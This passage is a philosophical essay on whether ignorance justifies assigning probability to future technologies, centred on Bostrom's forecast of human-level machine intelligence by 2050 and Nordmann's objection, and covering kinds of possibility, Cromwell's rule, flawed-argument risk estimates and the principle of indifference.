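# Ignorance, equal probability and the argument that a future technology cannot be ruled out

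## Bostrom's argument about the next fifty years and Nordmann's objection

Arguments about future technology often start from what nobody knows. Nobody has shown that a machine as intelligent as a human being, or a drug that stops ageing, is impossible, and some writers conclude that such a thing is possible, fairly likely, or at least worth preparing for. These conclusions need different support but are easily confused, as they were in a short dispute between two philosophers. Nick Bostrom (2000), in *When Machines Outsmart Humans*, argued that nobody had good reason to dismiss the prospect of human-level machine intelligence within fifty years, meaning a machine able to do the intellectual work humans can do. Alfred Nordmann (2007), in *If and Then*, objected that Bostrom had inferred equal probability from a mere lack of certainty.

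### Credence, uncertainty and equal probability

Suppose a bag holds 100 balls, some red and the rest white, and a player is about to draw one. The player's *credence* in red is how strongly the player believes that the ball will be red, expressed as a number from 0 to 1. A player who knows that 50 of the balls are red should have a credence of 0.5. Red and white are then *equiprobable*, meaning that they have equal probability, which for a claim and its denial is one half each. A player who knows that only 10 are red should have a credence of 0.1. This player cannot rule out red, but red and white are far from equiprobable.

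Now suppose nobody has told the player how many balls are red. The number is fixed, but the player doesn't know it. Philosophers call this *epistemic uncertainty*, which comes from what we do not know rather than from chance in the world. Much of the uncertainty about machine intelligence is of this kind, because the difficulty of the problem is fixed but unknown. Whether the player with the unknown bag should settle on a credence of 0.5 is an old and hard question. But the bag with 10 red balls already shows that lack of certainty is compatible with every credence above 0 and below 1, so anyone who infers 0.5 from it must have used a further premise.

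### Bostrom's case

Bostrom wrote the article in 1999, and the journal *Futures* printed it in 2003 as the centrepiece of a symposium. He begins by conceding that, half a century after the first computers, nobody had built a machine with the "general-purpose smartness" that humans pride themselves on. He also concedes that earlier forecasts had failed and that the problem might be too hard for human brains to solve.

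Bostrom goes on to argue that none of this is a good reason to conclude that machine intelligence will never come, and neither is people's fear of it. To assume that it is impossible or thousands of years away "seems at least as unwarranted as to make the opposite assumption". Anyone who leaves human-level artificial intelligence out of a description of the world in 2050 is relying on "a big assumption" that may easily prove wrong. Bostrom therefore argues that people ought to consider the possibility that engineers will build intelligent machines within fifty years.

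Nordmann later quoted those sentences, which serve as an introduction in Bostrom's article. Bostrom next says that leading researchers in artificial intelligence and robotics had recently argued for precisely this projection, and he then sets out some of their reasons. He discusses in turn the input devices, output devices, hardware and software that an artificial intelligence needs.

Bostrom regards input and output as trivial, because video cameras, speakers and robotic arms already exist. He treats hardware as a harder problem, measured in MIPS (millions of instructions per second). Typical estimates of the human brain's processing power ranged from 100 million to 100 billion MIPS, depending on the method and on how much optimisation one assumes. A good personal computer of the time managed about a thousand MIPS. The best supercomputer managed about 10 million, a tenth of the low estimate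 and a ten-thousandth of the high one. Bostrom uses the same figures to explain away the failures of the 1960s and 1970s, by saying that researchers then had less processing power than a cockroach has.

Bostrom projects future computing power using Moore's law, the observation that computing power had doubled every eighteen months to two years for half a century. IBM was planning a supercomputer, Blue Gene, that would exceed 1 billion MIPS in about 2005. The high estimate of the brain's computing power is 100 times that. Reaching it would take between six and seven doublings, or about thirteen years at two years each. That gives a date of about 2018, which agrees with Bostrom's "before 2019".

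The result holds without Blue Gene. Starting from 10 million MIPS in 1999, closing the ten-thousandfold gap takes a little over thirteen doublings. That is about 27 years if each doubling takes two years and 40 if each takes three, so the gap closes before 2050 either way. Bostrom grants that Moore's law is not really a law and could stop holding at any time, but the estimate leaves a wide margin, so his remark that the exact numbers do not matter much is fair.

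Bostrom's case is weaker on software, and he admits that it is hard to estimate rigorously how long the software will take to develop. He argues that a solution exists in principle, since humans have human-level intelligence, and then describes two ways people might reach it.

One approach is to find out how the brain works and copy it. Computational neuroscience was only about fifteen years old, but it had produced reasonably good models of the primary visual cortex, and engineers had built a silicon retina and a silicon cochlea. If progress continued, researchers might learn enough about the brain's lower-level processes and overall architecture to run the same design on a computer. The resulting system would be more like a toddler than an adult, and people would have to teach it.

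The other route, which Bostrom describes as more "science-fiction-like", depends on molecular nanotechnology, the anticipated ability to build things with atomic precision. Tiny machines would take apart a frozen or vitrified brain and record the position of every neuron and synapse. A computer would then run a detailed simulation of that brain, without anyone having to understand higher-level thought.

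Before describing either route, Bostrom notes in brackets that estimating the time is just as difficult for those who feel sure that artificial intelligence will stay out of reach for an extremely long time, and that "in the absence of evidence, we should not rule out either alternative". Credences of 0.02 and 0.98 both satisfy this condition, since neither rules out an alternative.

The rest of the article discusses the consequences of artificial minds. Anyone could copy one at almost no cost beyond the hardware. Machines would soon pass the human level, and Bostrom estimates that if Moore's law still held, they would think more than a hundred times faster than people within fourteen years (seven doublings give a factor of 128). They would speed up research in other fields, and they might act as independent agents with plans of their own. Bostrom concludes that there is "no warrant for dismissing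 the possibility" of machines with greater-than-human intelligence within fifty years, which he calls "a possibility that merits serious attention", and that such machines would change almost everything people care about.

### What the first critics disputed

Five commentators responded in *Futures*, and Bostrom answered them in the following issue. His reply, *Taking Intelligent Machines Seriously*, opens by restating the original thesis as three claims: people should assign "substantial probability" to machines outsmarting humans within fifty years; the event would have immense ramifications; and *consequently* the scenario deserves serious attention. This version is tidier and stronger than the article's claim that nobody has warrant for dismissing the scenario. A credence of 2% might be enough to make the article's claim true, but few people would call 2% substantial.

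Ellen Jenkins accepted that the scenario deserves attention but rejected the claim about probability. Jenkins thought Bostrom had confused progress towards the immediate goals of artificial intelligence with progress towards autonomous, hyper-intelligent beings. Bostrom replied that his argument did not require current research to aim at such beings, and that many researchers believed in the ambitious goal, though many others doubted it. Jenkins also found it astounding that anyone could call input and output trivial, given how much culture and emotion shape human perception. Bostrom pointed to people with severe sensory or motor deficits from early life, who develop normal cognitive faculties through channels far narrower than a computer's. Jenkins took the MIPS figures as a measure of intelligence, but Bostrom explained that they only estimate the hardware that a copy of human cognition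 would need.

Steve Fuller took nearly the opposite position, accepting the probability but doubting the importance. He thought history depends on knowledge that a critical mass of reasonably well-off people can use, and that Bostrom had given no reason to expect ordinary people to have access to superhuman computers. Bostrom answered that copies would be cheap, and that even a few such machines could have large effects through their inventions.

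Jerry Ravetz thought that anyone who knew how often information technology malfunctions would give up such fantasies. He argued that software has more bugs as it grows more complex. Bostrom thought this applied at best to classical artificial intelligence, in which programmers write the rules out explicitly. Brains work despite having unreliable components, so a machine modelled on the brain might tolerate errors too. Graham Molitor accepted the main contentions but observed that faster supercomputers than the one in the article already existed. Bostrom replied that he had written the article in 1999 and that computing power had kept growing in line with Moore's law. Rakesh Kapoor did not dispute the forecast either, but he objected that machine intelligence is undesirable and would do nothing about hunger, poverty or war.

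None of the objections that Bostrom answers concerns equal probability, but they show that a person can accept the claim about probability or the claim about attention without accepting both. Jenkins granted only the claim about attention, and Fuller granted only the one about probability. A critic of Bostrom has to specify which of the two claims the criticism is about.

### Nordmann's "if and then"

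Nordmann, a philosopher and historian of science at the Technical University of Darmstadt, approached the question through the ethics of nanotechnology, particularly the debate about technologies that would remove human limits, such as indefinite life extension or a direct interface between minds and machines. He criticised both supporters and opponents of these technologies for arguing as though the technologies were already coming.

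Nordmann called the pattern he found in this literature "if and then". A writer begins with a technical development that might occur and continues with a consequence that demands attention now. The development looks possible but improbable in the first half of the sentence and inevitable by the second. Nordmann describes this as foreshortening the conditional. One such argument is that if molecular manufacturing were achievable within 20 to 50 years, then we need to prepare for global abundance and a new organisation of the economy. The preparation is to start now, although it is still just as uncertain whether molecular manufacturing is achievable in that time.

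His clearest example concerns ageing. Nordmann accepts that it is legitimate to say that if people could ever conquer ageing, they would have to ask whether withholding the treatment amounts to murder. The foreshortened version drops this condition, so that anyone who doubts that research can deliver immortality in any relevant period is already complicit in murder, and no one needs to ask how likely success is.

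Extrapolating a trend can also make a speculative claim seem credible. Nordmann cites draft minutes from a workshop on brain–computer interfaces, devices that let paralysed patients spell out words by concentrating. Their speed had risen from 2 bits a minute in 2002 to 40 bits, about five letters, some four years later. The draft suggested that they could reach the speed of natural speech by 2020, "assuming a similar rate of progress". The result depends heavily on what "similar" means. If the devices gained the same number of bits each year, they would reach roughly 170 bits a minute by 2020, or about twenty letters, far slower than speech. If their speed grew by the same factor each year, it would pass a million bits a minute. Neither figure is a credible forecast, and a reader given only the date would not see how much it depends on the type of growth assumed.

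Nordmann especially criticizes people who extend Moore's law from computer chips to technology in general. He grants that it has been roughly true within the computer industry for some decades, because chip makers used it as a roadmap. Bostrom's hardware estimate concerns only that industry, so this criticism largely doesn't apply to it.

Nordmann objects to this pattern for several reasons. He thinks that foresight that depends on credulity does not deserve to be taken seriously, and that ethical concern is a scarce resource which people should not squander on incredible futures. He also holds that some questions about enhanced human beings are unintelligible, since nobody can really imagine being other than human. *Against nanoethics*, a blog post by someone who met Nordmann at a working group outside Edinburgh, reports a further worry that early ethical debate lends credence to futures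 whose likelihood nobody has rigorously tested, and that once these futures look inevitable, people forget that they can steer technology. Nordmann contrasts this with global warming, where the public and politicians first satisfied themselves that the trend was real or at least highly plausible, and only then looked for ways to slow it.

Nordmann was not against ethical thought about new technology as such. In *Mind the gap revisited*, Nordmann and Rip (2009) say it is important to consider the ethics of nanotechnology, as long as the effort does not end up as speculation. Nordmann's critique led to a lasting discussion among ethicists, and Grunwald starts from it in his account of how ethical reflection depends on assumptions about the future.

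### The quotation and the two charges

The passage on machine intelligence is the last in Nordmann's series of examples. Just before it, he criticises a different paper, in which Bostrom and Toby Ord suggest that much of the opposition to human enhancement may come from an irrational preference for the status quo. Nordmann complains that they reverse the burden of proof, and compares this to demanding that evolutionary biologists who cannot offer absolute proof accept creationism as one more unproven theory. He then says that Bostrom, in writing about machine intelligence, offers "just such an inference from lack of certainty to equiprobability". The sentences about the "opposite assumption", the world of 2050 and the next fifty years follow.

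After the quotation, Nordmann charges, "in other words", that Bostrom treats our not being sure that something is impossible as "sufficient reason to take its possibility seriously". This differs from the charge of equiprobability, which is that Bostrom drew a probability of one half from ignorance. The second charge concerns a rule for what to take seriously, and somebody could follow that rule while thinking the odds a thousand to one against. Nordmann does not define equiprobability, and his comparison with creationism suggests that he meant equal standing at least as much as equal numbers.

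Nordmann took the passage from a chapter, Bostrom (2006), *Welcome to a world of exponential change*, and not from *Futures*. The chapter appeared in *Better humans?*, a collection on human enhancement that Miller and Wilsdon (2006) edited for the London think tank Demos. Appleton (2006), in *Can technology make us more or less human?*, reported that people at the launch talked about smart pills, brain implants and very long lives. The neuroscientist Daniel Glaser protested there that speculation was running way ahead of the science. "We don't even know properly how our brains work," he said, which is a difficulty for anyone who hopes to build a mind by copying one.

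The chapter seems to have been a broader essay that reused the passage, rather than a reprint of the article. Its eleven pages covered nanotechnology, biotechnology and cognitive science as well as machine intelligence, so it may have had little room for MIPS estimates and routes to the software. Nordmann quotes from its second page and stops before any supporting argument. His references include neither the *Futures* article nor Bostrom's answer to the critics. As a response to a few sentences in a book on enhancement, his complaint may be fairer than it looks beside the 2003 article. Whether it also holds against the article depends on what one takes Bostrom to have concluded.

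### Three readings of the conclusion

One can read Bostrom as saying that human-level machine intelligence within fifty years is as likely as not, a credence of about 0.5. The words "at least as unwarranted as to make the opposite assumption" favour this reading. Two assumptions can both be unwarranted without being equally so. A player who knows that a bag holds 10 red balls and 90 white ones has no warrant for assuming that either colour will be drawn, but assuming red would be much the worse mistake. By saying that the sceptic's assumption is *at least as* unwarranted as its opposite, Bostrom denies that the evidence favours the sceptic, and a reader could easily take this to mean that machine intelligence within fifty years is no less likely than its absence. Bostrom had also gone further elsewhere. In the abstract of *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), he promises a case for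 believing that superhuman artificial intelligence will arrive within the first third of this century.

But the sentence about opposite assumptions does not concern the next fifty years. In it, Bostrom rejects the assumption that machine intelligence is impossible or will take thousands of years. Suppose a reader gives that assumption a credence of 0.5 and gives the other 0.5 to arrival at some time in the next two thousand years. If the second 0.5 is spread evenly over the period, the first fifty years get 0.5 × 50/2000, or 0.0125. The spread should not be even, and the early decades deserved a larger share given how computers were improving. Still, equal credence in the two assumptions in the sentence Nordmann quotes would leave the credence for arrival by 2050 almost entirely open. Bostrom would have needed an argument that the article does not contain to reach a credence of one half for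 that date.

Most of Bostrom's wording fits a weaker reading, that machine intelligence by 2050 is too likely to dismiss. In his abstract he writes that it "might well appear" within the half century. He also writes that a forecast that leaves it out "could well" be false, and that there is "no warrant for dismissing" it. The phrase "substantial probability" in his reply to the critics fits this reading too. Bostrom attaches no number to any of these phrases, and most of them would fit a credence of 0.1 or 0.2 as well as one of 0.6.

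On the remaining reading, Bostrom concludes that the prospect is worth attention. He writes that it "merits serious attention", that considering it is "important", and that nobody who thinks seriously about the future should ignore it. These claims about what people should do depend on how much is at stake as well as on how likely the event is.

Nordmann's charge that Bostrom treats the two outcomes as equally probable applies only if Bostrom means that the event is as likely as not. It does not apply to the claim that the prospect is too likely to dismiss, or that it deserves attention, because neither claim requires equal probabilities. Bostrom never says in the article that machine intelligence by 2050 is as likely as its absence, so Nordmann misdescribes his conclusion, though the phrase about the opposite assumption gave Nordmann some excuse.

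Nordmann's charge about taking things seriously is directed at the claim that the prospect deserves attention, and its force depends on the support for that claim. If the only support is that nobody can be sure the technology is impossible, Nordmann is right to object, since the same reasoning would earn serious attention for any invention that nobody has refuted. Bostrom, however, replies that the prospect deserves attention because it has a substantial probability and would have immense consequences, so he does not treat mere uncertainty as sufficient. The objection then becomes a question about where the substantial probability came from.

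Bostrom's argument has three components, which are hardware, software, and input and output. Suppose a reader in 2003 had a credence of 0.95 that adequate hardware would exist by 2050, and 0.99 that input and output would be good enough given the hardware. Let *s* be the reader's credence that somebody would also write the software by then, given the other two. The credence that all three would be in place is 0.95 × 0.99 × *s*, or about 0.94*s*. This is 0.47 if *s* is 0.5, about 0.09 if *s* is 0.1, and less than 0.01 if *s* is 0.01. The careful work on MIPS and Moore's law removes hardware as an obstacle, but the overall credence is then nearly equal to the reader's credence about software.

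On software, Bostrom offers "general plausibility-arguments". The human brain proves that intelligence is physically possible, but not that engineers can build it in fifty years. Copying the brain would require neuroscience to keep up its rapid progress into areas that nobody yet understood, and the scanning route would require a second technology that did not exist either. Bostrom describes work already under way and names the remaining steps, which raises *s* above what ignorance alone would allow, but he gives no rate of progress comparable to a doubling every two years. Software is also the only part of the argument where he says that without evidence we should not rule out either alternative. A reader who already thought *s* was 0.3 would find the article a reasonable defence of "substantial probability", but it would give someone who thought *s* was 0.01 little reason to change their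 mind.

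## What "possible" means and how much probability it brings

Bostrom's case depended on the software, and his firmest claim is that the software problem must have a solution, since humans are already intelligent. This is a claim about what is possible, but a machine can be possible in one sense and impossible in another, and evidence that settles the question in one sense may be irrelevant to the others.

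### Four kinds of possibility

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Varieties of Modality* (2012) gives examples of things that cannot be the case, for different reasons. No one can be both a bachelor and married, because "bachelor" means an unmarried man. Nothing can travel faster than light, because the laws of nature exclude it. Nobody can get from London to New York in under an hour, because nobody has built a plane that fast. Fred cannot be the killer, because the evidence shows he is innocent.

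Each example matches a kind of possibility. A thing is *logically possible* if its description contains no contradiction, *physically possible* if it breaks no law of nature, and *technically possible* if people could build it. It is *epistemically possible* for a person if it may be so for all that person knows. *Epistemic Modality*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, uses the example that it might rain tomorrow, given what we know about the weather.

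Anything people can build obeys the laws of nature, and anything that obeys them has a consistent description, but not everything with a consistent description can be built. To separate physical from technical possibility, Nordmann draws on the logician Alasdair Urquhart, who contrasted machines that exist only as mathematical objects with devices that somebody could construct. Urquhart's example is a Turing machine, an idealised computer with unlimited memory, that passes for a human in conversation. One such machine would look up a stored reply for every conversation it might meet. If a conversation had forty remarks, and each could be any of a thousand sentences, the machine would need 10¹²⁰ entries. The observable universe has only about 10⁸⁰ atoms, so nobody could build the machine, even though its description is consistent.

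Technical possibility also changes with time, as the plane example suggests. In *Future value change*, Hopster (2022) uses the term "real possibilities" for whatever could develop from the state of the world at a given moment, and notes that they become closer or more remote over time. A forecaster who calls a machine technically possible therefore has to say by what date.

Epistemic possibility does not fit into this order, because it depends on what somebody knows. Gold has atomic number 79, and on a common view nothing with a different number could be gold. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, people who had not yet done the chemistry had no evidence to exclude 78. Gold with atomic number 78 was epistemically possible for them, though no engineer could ever have made it. Learning more usually narrows the range of epistemic possibilities, so the person who knows least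 about a subject can rule out least. Somebody in a cellar, for example, cannot rule out fine weather until they look out of a window and see rain.

### Three machines

A perpetual motion machine would do useful work forever without drawing energy from anywhere. It is logically possible because its description contains no contradiction, but physically impossible because it would break the law of conservation of energy. Whether it is epistemically possible depends on what a person knows. A millwright in 1600 had never heard of the conservation of energy and could truthfully say that, for all he knew, such a machine might work. A physicist today can rule it out with near certainty.

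A molecular assembler would make objects by placing individual atoms or small molecules. Works in Progress' *Nanotechnology’s spring* (2022), a hopeful magazine article, finds nothing in the proposals that violates a law of nature. Living cells already do something similar. In humans, the ribosome, which makes proteins, joins about two amino acids a second. But it works only in the watery interior of the cell and makes only chains of amino acids.

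A general assembler would face further problems. A strut of aluminium five atoms thick would be too floppy to use, electrons can jump between wires less than three nanometres apart, and a cosmic ray could disable a machine by displacing one atom. The article's remedies are diamond struts, wider spacing and spare parts. These are sensible, but they don't show whether the whole machine would work.

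A machine with human-level intelligence was in a similar position in 2003, when Bostrom's article appeared. The idea contained no known contradiction, and the existence of human brains suggested that no law of nature ruled it out. Nobody knew whether people could build such a machine by 2050.

| | Logically possible | Physically possible | Technically possible | Epistemically possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
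| Perpetual motion machine | Yes | No | No | Only for people who do not know the physics |
| Molecular assembler | Yes | Very probably | Unknown | Yes |
| Human-level machine, as of 2003 | Yes | Yes, if intelligence is a physical process | Unknown for 2050 | Yes |

Anyone who says "we cannot rule it out" is reporting only the last column. The millwright could have said it about perpetual motion as truthfully as Bostrom said it about machine intelligence. The sentence describes the speaker's evidence, and a listener who wants to know about the other columns has to ask what that evidence is.

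### From the laws of physics to a working device

In a lecture to the American Physical Society in December 1959, published as *There's Plenty of Room at the Bottom* (Feynman, 1960), the physicist Richard Feynman considered building things out of single atoms. He said that the principles of physics, as far as he could see, did not "speak against the possibility of maneuvering things atom by atom". He thought it would be possible "in principle" for a physicist to make any substance that a chemist wrote down, by putting the atoms where the chemist said. Many people treat this passage, which Dupuy and Grinbaum (2005) quote in *Living with Uncertainty*, as the starting point of nanotechnology.

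Feynman is making a claim about physical possibility, and he hedges even that with "as far as I can see" and "I think". In this passage he describes no engineering beyond the instruction to put the atoms down. Elsewhere in the lecture, Works in Progress reports, he considered how it might be done. Robot hands, controlled by a person's own hands, would make hands and tools a quarter of their size, which would make still smaller ones, and so on until the hands could move single atoms. This was an idea for a method, which might or might not work. Feynman does not predict in the quoted passage that physicists will one day make any substance to order.

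Nordmann complains that many promises about nanotechnology depend on the unexamined assumption that engineers can make anything that does not flatly contradict the laws of nature. He makes this complaint in a note to the sentence in which he accuses Bostrom of treating uncertainty as a sufficient reason, and he regards the two as the same mistake.

Nordmann (2008), in *Philosophy of NanoTechnoScience*, explains why people so easily claim that a technology is possible. Physicists developed theories such as Newtonian and quantum mechanics for well-behaved phenomena in controlled laboratory conditions. Matter at the scale of a few nanometres lies between the classical and quantum domains and is much messier, so researchers stretch theories from both to explain what they see. These theories rule some things out, but they do not show which of the remaining things will be too unstable or irregular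 to use. Scientific papers describe the successes and leave out the struggle to control the material. He argues that this leaves a notion of technical possibility "hardly more substantial than that of logical possibility".

One of Nordmann's examples comes close to what Feynman had in mind. Don Eigler and Erhard Schweizer arranged 35 xenon atoms to spell "IBM", and others took the picture of the result as proof that people could now move atoms at will. Nordmann thinks the work was equally evidence of how hard it is to control individual atoms, a difficulty the picture does not show. He also mentions carbon nanotubes, which manufacturers had been selling for years while researchers still complained that no two batches were alike.

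The physicist David Deutsch, by contrast, says in a remark quoted by Works in Progress that if the laws of physics permit something, only "not knowing how" can prevent it from being technologically possible. He may well be right, but this does not help a forecaster much, because the would-be builders of an assembler lack that knowledge and might need ten years or a thousand to acquire it.

Nordmann can show that Feynman's remark leaves the technical question open, but he has not shown that the answer is probably no. He wants researchers to pay more attention to the limits of what they can control, though he concedes that nobody yet has a straightforward way to describe those limits at the nanoscale.

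### What the human brain proves

Bostrom has better evidence than Feynman had. Feynman knew of no law against arranging atoms one by one, but there might have been a law he did not know. Bostrom can point to humans, who have human-level intelligence, "so it is evidently possible". Nothing that exists breaks a law of nature, known or unknown, so the brain is a counterexample to the claim that no physical system could be intelligent.

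Bostrom's argument from brains to software also assumes that a brain is intelligent because of the computations it performs and that a computer could perform them too. He sees no reason why the brain's algorithms would not work equally well in silicon. Someone who thinks intelligence depends on the chemistry of living cells would reject this assumption and accept the brain only as proof that some physical systems are intelligent. If the assumption is true, the software problem has a solution, which is all Bostrom claims when he says it can be solved "in principle".

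Proof that a technology is possible doesn't show when it will arrive. The existence of birds proved that heavier-than-air flight was possible, and a Roman engineer could have known this as well as the Wright brothers, who flew in 1903. If it had been a good reason to expect aeroplanes within fifty years, it would have been an equally good reason in every earlier century, and people who relied on it would have been wrong for about two thousand years. Likewise, the existence of human brains doesn't show when computers will match them, because it was as certain in 1500 as in 2003.

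An example shows how much the proof can contribute. Suppose a reader who has not yet thought about brains has a credence of 0.2 that human-level machines are physically impossible, 0.08 that somebody will build one by 2050, and 0.72 that they are physically possible but nobody will build one by then. After thinking about brains, the reader rules out the first option. The other two credences must now add up to 1, so the reader divides each by 0.8. The credence in a machine by 2050 rises from 0.08 to 0.10, and the credence that nobody will build one by then rises from 0.72 to 0.90. The odds between these two remain one to nine. If the reader had never doubted that such machines were physically possible, the proof would not have changed either credence.

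A natural example does not show engineers how to proceed. Works in Progress points out that birds use their wings for both lift and thrust, while aeroplanes have wings for lift and engines for thrust. People have built flapping machines, but they are much less capable than aeroplanes. This could count for or against Bostrom. Copying the brain might be a poor method, but there might be an easier one that does not resemble a brain, and Bostrom allows for methods that nobody has thought of yet.

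He bases his figure of fifty years on the growth of computing power and the progress of neuroscience, and does not claim to derive it from the existence of brains. Computing power and neuroscience are the right kind of reasons, because nobody could have cited them in 1500.

### Why "more than zero" sets no minimum

Many philosophers and statisticians accept a rule that seems to imply that a probability follows from epistemic possibility alone. The statistician Dennis Lindley called it Cromwell's rule, after Oliver Cromwell's plea to the Church of Scotland in 1650 to "think it possible that you may be mistaken". It allows a credence of 0 only in logical falsehoods and a credence of 1 only in logical truths. Philosophers call a closely related principle *regularity*. Easwaran (2014), in *Regularity and Hyperreal Credences*, states it as the requirement that a rational person give credence 0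 only to what that person considers impossible, in the sense of being certain it is false.

The usual defence is that people with a credence of 0 in a claim cannot learn from evidence for it. On the standard account, a person who receives new evidence multiplies the odds on a claim by how many times likelier the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false, so odds of 0 stay at 0 whatever the evidence. Lindley suggested a credence of one in a million that the moon is made of green cheese. If astronauts then brought back samples that were ten million times likelier on the cheese theory, the odds would rise from about one to a million to about ten to one, a credence of about 0.91.

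Easwaran does not think this defence succeeds. On other accounts of learning, a person can raise a credence from 0 after discovering something that also had a credence of 0. There are also claims that nobody can rule out, but for which every positive probability seems too high. One is that a fair coin, tossed forever, will land heads every time. The probability of twenty heads in a row is already below one in a million, and with enough further tosses it falls below any given positive number. David Lewis and Brian Skyrms proposed to save regularity by using infinitesimals, quantities greater than zero but smaller than every ordinary positive number. Easwaran argues that infinitesimals make finer distinctions than people's beliefs contain. *Is Strict Coherence Coherent?* goes further and argues against regularity as a requirement of rationality.

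The dispute makes little difference to arguments about technology. Even if regularity is correct, it requires only a credence above zero, however small. There also cannot be a minimum credence above zero that everything epistemically possible deserves. In 2003 nobody could rule out any of the roughly 365,000 days in the next thousand years as the day the first human-level machine would start working. The first machine can arrive on only one of those days, so the credences for all of them cannot add up to more than 1. If every day had the same minimum, it could be no higher than 1 in 365,000, or about 0.0003%. Using seconds instead of days lowers the limit by a further factor of 86,400.

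Cromwell's rule requires giving some credence to anything whose description contains no contradiction, including a perpetual motion machine. The rule therefore cannot be used to determine which inventions to expect.

### When the proof of impossibility may be wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, offer a stronger argument, which begins with human error. Their subject is catastrophe, particularly the fear that a particle collider might destroy the Earth, but their reasoning applies to any claim that something is extremely unlikely or impossible. Whoever makes such a claim has an argument for it, and the argument may contain a mistake. The probability it yields is therefore the probability of the event *if the argument is sound*. For an event X, the overall probability is

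P(X) = P(X|sound) × P(sound) + P(X|flawed) × P(flawed).

Suppose experts calculate that a catastrophe X has a one-in-a-billion chance of happening. This is P(X|sound), the probability of X if their argument is sound. Suppose also that the argument has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, and that P(X|flawed), the probability of X if it is flawed, is one in a thousand. The total probability of X is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the experts' figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw.

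The smaller an official risk estimate is, the less it affects the total risk once we allow for the chance that the argument behind it is flawed. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), the physicist Michelangelo Mangano once spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ that the Large Hadron Collider would cause a black-hole disaster. If the argument behind that figure had a one-in-ten-thousand chance of being flawed, and a flaw would mean a one-in-a-million chance of disaster, the total would be about 10⁻¹⁰, whether the original estimate was 10⁻⁴⁰ or 10⁻²⁰.

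As evidence of how often arguments are flawed, Ord and colleagues cite a study of medical journals which estimated that between 0.1% and 1% of papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. They treat this as a lower bound because many flawed papers are never retracted. Another study found errors in about 11% of the statistical results in a sample from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, though most were rounding or copying mistakes.

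The mistake may also be in the theory or in the model that applies it. Lord Kelvin calculated from the Earth's heat that it was 20 to 40 million years old, before anyone knew about radioactive heating. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test understood the theory but left a reaction of lithium-7 out of their model. They expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons, but the actual yield was 15 megatons.

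The formula can be used to reply to anyone who claims to have proved an invention impossible. Let X be the event that somebody builds it by a certain date. If the proof is sound, X cannot happen, so P(X|sound) is 0 and the first term disappears. If the proof has a 5% chance of being flawed, then P(X) is 5% of P(X|flawed). With P(X|flawed) at one half, P(X) is 2.5%, which many people would think worth some attention. With P(X|flawed) at one in a thousand, P(X) is 0.005%, or one in twenty thousand. The two results differ by a factor of 500, even though the chance of a flaw is the same.

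### Where the last factor comes from

A flawed proof that an invention is impossible does not make the invention likely, because a bad argument can have a true conclusion. Ord and colleagues give a real example from collider safety. Experts had argued that collider experiments were safe partly because the Earth and other bodies had survived natural collisions for so long. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that observers will always find that their own planet has survived, however dangerous such collisions are, so its survival is weaker evidence than it looks. An earlier analysis had put the risk from one kind of disaster below two in a billion per year. After correcting for the survival bias, Tegmark and Bostrom put the risk from accelerators below one in a trillion, so the flaw in the experts' argument had not made a catastrophe any more likely.

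If a proof that the laws of nature forbid a machine is flawed, the machine may still be impossible, and even if it is possible, people would have to build it in time. So P(X|flawed) is the product of two probabilities. Someone might put the chance that the machine is physically possible, given the flaw, at 0.5, and the chance that engineers would then build it by the date at 0.02. P(X|flawed) is then 0.01, and with a 5% chance of a flaw, P(X) is 0.05%.

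The three machines differ mainly in these factors. For perpetual motion, the chance of physical possibility stays tiny even if somebody finds a mistake in one textbook argument, because physicists have many other grounds for the conservation of energy. Ord and colleagues point out that independent arguments reduce the room for error. If two each have a 5% chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is only 0.25%. For the human-level machine, the chance of physical possibility is close to 1, because the brain is an existing example. The remaining factor is the chance that somebody writes the software in time, which Bostrom's article left open. The assembler falls in between, because the ribosome is only a partial precedent.

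Ord and colleagues do not claim to know the last factor, P(X|flawed). For the collider, they write, few would dispute that we have "very little idea" what it is. They work backwards from the stakes. If the Earth's destruction means at least 6.5 billion deaths, society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths, and the safety argument has a one-in-ten-thousand chance of being flawed, then P(X|flawed) must be below 0.15% for the risk to be acceptable. They consider it overly bold to assume so low a figure without a substantive argument. That may be a good reason to ask physicists for more work on safety, but it does not make 0.15%, or any other figure, the probability of disaster. A forecaster who wants to know whether a machine will exist by 2050 cannot work backwards in this way.

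They also consider the objection that their method would forbid dropping a pencil, since nobody can prove that this will not destroy the world. They answer partly that there is no plausible mechanism for this, and that *not* dropping the pencil seems just as likely to be disastrous. So they, too, require more than the absence of a disproof. Hopster similarly calls a possibility "realistic" only if what we know does not exclude it and also gives it some positive support, such as a well-understood mechanism or a historical precedent. Bostrom tries to provide such a mechanism by describing how neuroscientists might copy the brain. His description can raise P(X|flawed), though Hopster's condition does not determine by how much.

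In practice the number usually comes from expert judgement. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), which discusses risks from AI, argues that this is normal in risk management, where probabilities are often imprecise and contested but people have to use them when they cannot avoid a choice. This is reasonable if the experts know something about mechanisms, precedents or rates of progress. If they don't, they may settle on one half because, once the proof has failed, nothing seems to favour either answer. The 2.5% in the example above depends on that choice. Choosing one half repeats, inside the formula, the step from lack of certainty to equal probability that Nordmann objected to. It needs its own justification, such as the principle of indifference, which says that outcomes we have no reason to tell apart should receive equal credence.

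## Whether ignorance justifies equal probabilities

Under the principle of indifference, possibilities get equal probabilities when there is no reason to favour any of them. If nobody knows whether an invention will arrive, this means a credence of one half, which can look like the only fair choice because any other would favour one answer without a reason. Van Fraassen (1989), in *Indifference*, recounts three centuries of argument about the principle and remarks that many philosophers now find it obviously wrong, though it once seemed obviously right.

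### The rule from Laplace to Keynes

In *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* (1814), the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace defined a probability as the number of favourable cases divided by the number of possible cases. The cases must be equally possible, by which he meant that we are "equally undecided" about them. Two throws of a coin can turn out in four equally possible ways, and three of them include heads, so the probability of at least one head is 3/4.

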